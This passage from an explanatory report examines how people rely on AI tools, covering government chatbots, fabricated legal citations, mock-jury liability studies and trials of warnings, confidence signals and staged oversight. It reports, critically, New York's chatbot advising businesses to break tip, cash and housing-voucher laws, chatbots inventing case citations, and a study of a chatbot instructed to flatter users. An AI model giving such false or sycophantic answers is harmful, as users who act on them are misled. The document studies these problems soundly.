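| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

Users' ratings may have differed from the experts' for reasons other than poor judgment. The first trial invited people from sign-in pages, while the last invited them from 112 pages about subjects such as employment insurance and public service pensions, where questions tend to be more complex. A correct answer can also be unhelpful, for example if it tells someone that only a phone call will solve the problem. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them. Still, an agency that relied on these ratings would have concluded that its service was getting worse, when the experts found it getting slightly better.

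Satisfaction with GOV.UK Chat barely changed while its accuracy improved. In the first pilot, just under 65% of 157 users were satisfied. For the latest pilot, the figure was 64% in a survey of app users, but with only 45 responses, the true share could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Slower answers may partly explain why better accuracy did not raise satisfaction. Newer models were more powerful but slower, and an average answer took 10.7 seconds. The Government Digital Service found that people were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers.

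Users also asked the Canadian service several hundred questions about itself in the second trial, so its developers added an "About" page that the system could read. Adding the measured accuracy for each subject to that page would help these users more than the government's logo does.

### New York's official wrong answers

New York City's chatbot delivered much less than its official name suggested. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules, as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service. THE CITY (2024), a local news organisation, quotes a press release's promise of "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

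In early 2024, reporters from THE CITY and The Markup tested the chatbot and found that it told businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot approved of employers taking a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal, and of shops refusing cash, which a city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

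The city kept the chatbot running but added a warning not to use its answers "as legal or professional advice", which left few safe uses for a tool meant to explain legal duties to businesses. The city also corrected some of the answers and appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed closing it to save money. By 4 February, the city had taken it down.

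This case is often cited as a warning about trust in official chatbots, but nobody measured how many business owners believed the answers or acted on them. Some may have trusted the chatbot because it was the city's, and others may have dismissed it after one absurd reply. The case does show that an official name guarantees little about accuracy. Canada's service and New York's both answered from government pages, but users could not have told from the branding that Canada's was right about 19 times in 20 and that New York's got the minimum wage wrong.

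More people will soon have to make that judgement. The US federal government launched a chatbot at America.gov in September 2026. Washenko (2026) reports in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that the administration wants the site to become the main portal for federal services.

### What false citations in court can show

Courts provide some of the clearest examples of over-reliance in everyday use. Judges have penalised lawyers for filing documents that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Looking up the cases would have exposed the error, so each filing is good evidence that somebody accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it.

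Counting these cases is little help in judging whether general assistants or legal products are more dangerous, because nobody has a reliable total of the filings prepared with either. Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with general assistants, 100 of which contain invented cases, and 10,000 filings with legal products, 20 of which do. General assistants would then be behind five times as many court cases, but the rate would be twice as high for legal products (0.2% compared with 0.1%).

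Courts also discover some kinds of error more often than others. An opponent who can't find a cited case will soon tell the judge, but somebody has to read a real case closely to notice that it doesn't support the argument. Legal products that link their answers to real documents may mostly make the second kind of error, so court records may make them look safer than they are.

Even a complete record would not show why the lawyer trusted the answer. A lawyer who used several tools for one document may not know which one produced the false citation.

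Similarly, a rule that let lawyers check a specialist product less closely than a general assistant would make sense for a product the lawyer had tested on similar work and found accurate. The "specialist" label alone would not justify the rule, given how often specialist legal tools hallucinated when Magesh and colleagues tested them.

### Blame for overruling an AI

Doctors may face blame for rejecting an AI's correct answers, just as lawyers get into trouble for accepting false ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan, which in one of the two cases was bleeding in the brain. Some read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too.

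| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that this share, too, was smaller when jurors learned the AI's error rate. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect".

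In these scenarios the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so the experiment doesn't show that jurors punish doctors merely for overruling an AI. A doctor who correctly ignores a false alarm has missed nothing and is unlikely to face this kind of lawsuit. Some extra blame is also reasonable, because the radiologist had set aside a correct warning.

How much blame a radiologist deserves for dismissing a correct AI warning depends on how often such warnings are correct. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a bleed, and it flags 9 of those along with 50 healthy ones. Only 9 of its 59 warnings, about 15%, are right, so a radiologist who disagrees with one is usually correct. Jurors who don't know this may treat a single correct warning as proof of carelessness.

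Doctors can't know in advance which warnings are correct, so the risk of a lawsuit gives them a reason to act on doubtful ones. Bernstein worries that doctors will order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. In usage records, such a doctor would look like someone who overtrusts the AI, even if the doctor thought the warning was wrong. Managers at Penda Health created a similar incentive by tracking unresolved alerts.

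How a doctor works with the AI also affects how jurors judge the doctor. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports on a follow-up study by the same team. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who reached a wrong conclusion after reviewing the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same conclusion. A hospital could reduce its doctors' legal risk by requiring a second look, but busy radiologists may not have the time.

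In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Such data would help doctors decide when to overrule a tool, and the mock trials suggest that jurors who saw it would be more lenient.

The mock trials concerned software that reads scans. They did not test whether jurors would blame a doctor more for rejecting advice from a hospital-approved clinical assistant than for rejecting the same advice from ChatGPT. If so, doctors would have a reason to follow the narrow tool more often even if it were no more accurate.

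## Trials of designs meant to match reliance to accuracy

A good design makes people accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting about as many right ones. Making people suspicious of everything doesn't achieve this, because they reject right answers along with wrong ones. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on over-reliance on generative AI and listed explanations, stated uncertainty and designs that force people to think among the emerging remedies. Most trials of these remedies give people a single unfamiliar chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence about trust carried over from another assistant.

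### Warnings and disclaimers

The simplest design is a standing reminder that the tool can be wrong. The German university's chatbot had no such reminder in its chat window. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one on 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time.

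One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a request to verify it, because the model might lack information about their situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

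| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two columns (p = 0.04). This is modest evidence, because if none of the three designs worked, at least one would still do this well by chance about 11% of the time. The disclaimer had no clear benefit in a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task. Bo and colleagues expect users to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

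Highlighting and implicit answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but probably also less likely to follow right advice. When people were wrong and the advice was right, they followed it 52% of the time, down from 66%. That drop was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 64 such cases, so a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

The tool's accuracy determines whether this trade is worthwhile. Suppose a user disagrees with a tool on 100 answers, and highlighting has the same effect as in this trial. If the tool is right on 50 of them, highlighting prevents nine switches to wrong answers and seven to right ones. If the tool is right on 90, highlighting prevents about two switches to wrong answers and 13 to right ones. A design that improves users' decisions in a trial where half the advice is wrong could therefore harm the users of an accurate tool.

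Some warnings have no detectable effect. In an experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 people read a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants failed a later question about what they had read on the data sources, but the result was much the same among those who passed.

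Participants' trust in the chatbot was linked far more strongly to their attitude to chatbots in general than to the warning. Cohen's f, a measure of effect size, was 0.55 for attitude and 0.07 for the warning. The researchers asked about attitudes after the chat, so the chat may have influenced the answers, but the gap is large. Everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so the experiment could not test whether the warning would help people catch errors.

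In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a more specific warning did change opinions of the chatbot. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in its competence by 0.11 standard deviations. The same warning lowered users' belief that they had been in the right by 0.08, which was not significant, and barely changed their willingness to make amends.

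The title suggests a sharper contrast between opinion and influence than the results support. The falls of 0.11 and 0.08 are nearly the same size, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.19 in users' belief that they were right. A safer conclusion is that the warning had little effect on either. Every participant got flattering advice, so the experiment also can't show whether the warning would have put people off sound advice.

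### Signals attached to each answer

A signal on each answer could in principle help users decide which ones to check, because it can differ between right and wrong answers, whereas a standing warning stays the same.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, sources or a combination of these.

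People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence signal rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.62. They also rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The researchers had set the confidence level independently of correctness, so high confidence raised ratings for right and wrong answers alike. No real signal is perfectly accurate, but one that showed high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one might double the gap in ratings to about 0.3 points, which would still be small.

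The type of signal stopped mattering once people learned whether the answer was right, presumably because they no longer needed an estimate. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment does not show whether they would have acted on the answers. Interviews with eight users suggest a problem with confidence percentages. Some users read them as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, which would be a reason to check less.

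Designers can also express uncertainty in the wording of the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI that was right on four. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These people agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no such phrases, and their own answers were correct 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9%. An impersonal version, such as "It's unclear, but", had smaller effects that were not significant.

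These averages imply how often people accepted right and wrong answers, because every question had two possible answers and the AI was right on half of them. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 67% without the phrases to 52% with them, while acceptance of right answers did not fall (about 95% without and 98% with). These figures are approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model, but this is the pattern a good design should produce.

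It is less clear how the phrases did this. The researchers added them at random, so they could not have shown people which answers were wrong. People who saw them were about as accurate on the AI's confident answers (73.6%) as on its hesitant ones (75.7%). The phrases may have made people more careful with the whole system, or the groups may have differed by chance. People who saw doubt expressed in the first person were less willing to use the system again. Even they did no better than people who had no AI and mostly searched the web, who got 74.2% right.

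A tool can give users sources to check instead of a confidence estimate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether its answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
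|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations led people to accept more of both. Adding sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

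Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better even without opening a source.

The sources in this experiment were real and mostly relevant. Legal research tools sometimes cite a real case that does not support the answer, and a user who sees the link without opening it may trust the answer more. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could do harm this way but did not test it.

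They also found that people noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the questions may account for part of the difference. Developers could use software to flag contradictions, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

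### Stating the error rate

Telling users how accurate a new tool is would be an obvious way to correct a wrong expectation carried over from another assistant. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy people at a Canadian university searched sonar images for mines with the help of an automated detector. The detector was right on 83% of images throughout, but it had two settings, one with more false alarms and the other with more missed mines. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

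The people who got this information trusted the detector more. They were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings, while the others reported more mines when the detector raised more false alarms. But the informed group was no better at telling images with mines from images without them.

One reason may be that users need to know how often alarms are right and how often unmarked images are really clear, which is different from the false-alarm rate. Both figures can be worked out from the detector's results on 50 images with a mine and 50 without.

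| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that were clear | 80% | 88% |

A well-calibrated user would trust alarms more under the first setting and unmarked images more under the second. The participants' instructions did not include these figures. Participants read that false alarms would occur on 12% or 24% of trials, but those were the rates for images without a mine. The rates across all images were 6% and 12%.

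The same applies to a narrow assistant that publishes a single accuracy figure. A pharmacist needs to know how often the assistant's dose recommendations are right and how often it misses a dangerous drug combination, and an average over both could hide a serious weakness in either.

The effect of a published accuracy figure also depends on how much weight users give it. Suppose a user expects 95% accuracy, based on the equivalent of 20 past cases, and then reads that the tool got 140 of 200 test questions right. Under the Beta-binomial rule, a user who gives the test the same weight as 200 answers from their own use would expect (19 + 140) / 220, or 72%. A user who gives it the weight of only ten answers would still expect 87%. If people learn as slowly from their own use as they did in the Biswas experiment, a published figure could prevent months of overtrust if they believe it. But they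 may not believe it. The German dermatologists knew how accurate their AI was and still rarely accepted its corrections.

### Making people work for the answer

Other designs are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace. In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In the others, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first.

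With these added steps, people accepted 48% of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, compared with 64% in the ordinary designs. The three kinds of step did not differ significantly. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the fall from 30% to 26% was not significant.

The added steps did not make people more accurate overall. People removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with the steps and 56% without them. On the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, correct choices rose from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% for people who had no AI. For the overall figure to stay almost level, correct choices on the remaining questions must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, so the steps seem to have made people less accurate when the AI was right.

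Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from these designs. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. A company that adds such designs to its assistant may lose users to one that doesn't.

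Later tests confirm that requiring more effort can reduce over-reliance, but it can still make people less likely to use good advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that giving people only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions in two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. In the jar task, however, leaving GPT-4o's answer implicit made people less likely to adjust towards good advice (67% compared with 91%) as well as bad advice (57% compared with 85%). Answering first does not reliably prevent over-reliance, since everyone in that trial did so and those who saw plain advice on the law school questions still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time.

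A gentler approach is to make checking easy and leave the decision to the user. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's answer to each and a button that opened a web search for the question. The chatbot was right about half the time. A browser extension recorded which sites people visited, so the study did not rely on participants' memory.

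Checking was a habit. For every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one site that was not an AI tool, while 63 never visited one. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more in general checked less, and they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. If users carry that trust over to a new tool, it could do harm by determining in advance whether they check its answers. The evidence is correlational, and participants rated their trust after the task, so the experience may have affected the ratings.

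Everyone in this experiment had the search button, so it can't show whether the button helped. Consulting another AI was associated with somewhat higher accuracy, but visiting more ordinary websites was not, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm version with emojis roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was about as large, though it just missed statistical significance. A plainer tone would probably lower acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which makes it more useful for an unreliable tool than for a reliable one.

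### Designs aimed at carry-over

None of these trials gave people a general assistant and then a narrow tool, so they did not test whether a design stops users from judging the tool by the assistant. The designs in this part are mostly proposals, and the evidence for them comes from experiments on related questions.

The simplest proposal is to name the base model. Bo and colleagues point out that calling a chatbot ChatGPT or a generic assistant can affect how accurate people expect it to be, but they did not vary the name. Naming the model gives users a reason to judge the tool by their experience with the model in other products, which misleads them if the tool performs differently. A developer could reduce this risk by stating what it changed and how the finished tool scored.

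A more informative design would show users where the narrow tool does worse than the general one. Suppose a legal assistant gets 95% of contract summaries and 70% of questions about precedents right, while a general assistant gets 90% and 80% right. A lawyer with equal numbers of both tasks would get right answers 82.5% of the time from the legal tool alone, 85% from the general assistant alone, and 87.5% by using each for the task it does better. The closest test is the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, in which people who saw an AI's real scores adjusted their expectations within a few rounds, but it did not compare two AI tools. Because a company has little commercial reason to advertise a competitor's strengths, an independent tester or the hospital or law firm that buys the tool would be more likely to provide such a comparison.

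Practice cases would let users see the tool fail before anything depends on its answers. Participants in the mine-detection experiment saw examples of a correct alarm, a false alarm and a missed mine, but both groups saw them, so the experiment could not measure the examples' effect.

The choice of practice cases can mislead users about how accurate a tool is. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, but its developer wants to show every type of failure and picks ten practice cases, five of which the tool gets wrong. Suppose also that a user starts out expecting 95% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of 20 past cases. If the user takes the practice cases for a fair sample, they would end up expecting (19 + 5) / 30, or 80%. The developer would have to tell users that it picked the failures deliberately and how often they really occur. Even then, one failure on an easy question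 might put people off a good tool, since they tend to judge an AI harshly for mistakes a person would not make.

Giving each tool its own name and design would weaken the link users see between the tools, rather than explain it. Of the proposals, this one has the most direct support. Longoni and colleagues stopped distrust from spreading between algorithms by telling people that the algorithms had little in common. But their participants judged news stories rather than using the algorithms, and the study did not examine misplaced trust.

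A new name may not be enough if the product keeps the chat format, which can itself add credibility. In a second sunscreen experiment, with 1,059 people, participants found the same text more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. This was true whether they thought the text came from a chatbot or a scientist.

Separate identities can also hide a connection that users need to know about. If an update makes the base model invent more citations, someone who notices this in the general assistant should also become more careful with the legal tool. Naming the base model makes users more likely to make that connection, so a developer should decide whether to name it based on how closely the two products' accuracy is linked. The name is useful if the tool is just the general assistant with a new logo, but a separate identity makes more sense if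 the tool's accuracy depends mainly on its own document search.

### Oversight that loosens by stages

All of these designs try to correct the user's judgement, but an institution can instead limit reliance on a new tool until the tool has its own record. Utah is doing this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. In the pilot, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

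The first stage can reveal common faults but not rare ones. An AI that prescribes wrongly for one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. The second stage is therefore much more informative, but its reviews can only correct a mistake after the patient has the prescription, which is easier to accept for acne cream than for heart drugs.

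The weekly samples matter most if the AI changes. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and a new base model raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one error would rise from 18% to 64%. Because some samples contained errors even before the change, the physician might need several weeks to be sure that something was wrong. Going back to full approval whenever the developer replaces the model would avoid that delay.

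The stages control how much the state relies on the AI, but not how much patients do. Some users of GOV.UK Chat took the crown logo as a sign that the AI was always right. Patients may take state approval the same way and fail to question an unsuitable prescription.

Staged oversight also depends on the physicians' vigilance. After approving dozens of sound prescriptions, a physician may check the next one less closely, and the record would then look better than it should because some errors were missed. Utah could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions for invented patients to the queue and counting how many the physicians reject. If they caught eight out of ten, five errors found among real prescriptions would suggest a true total of about six.
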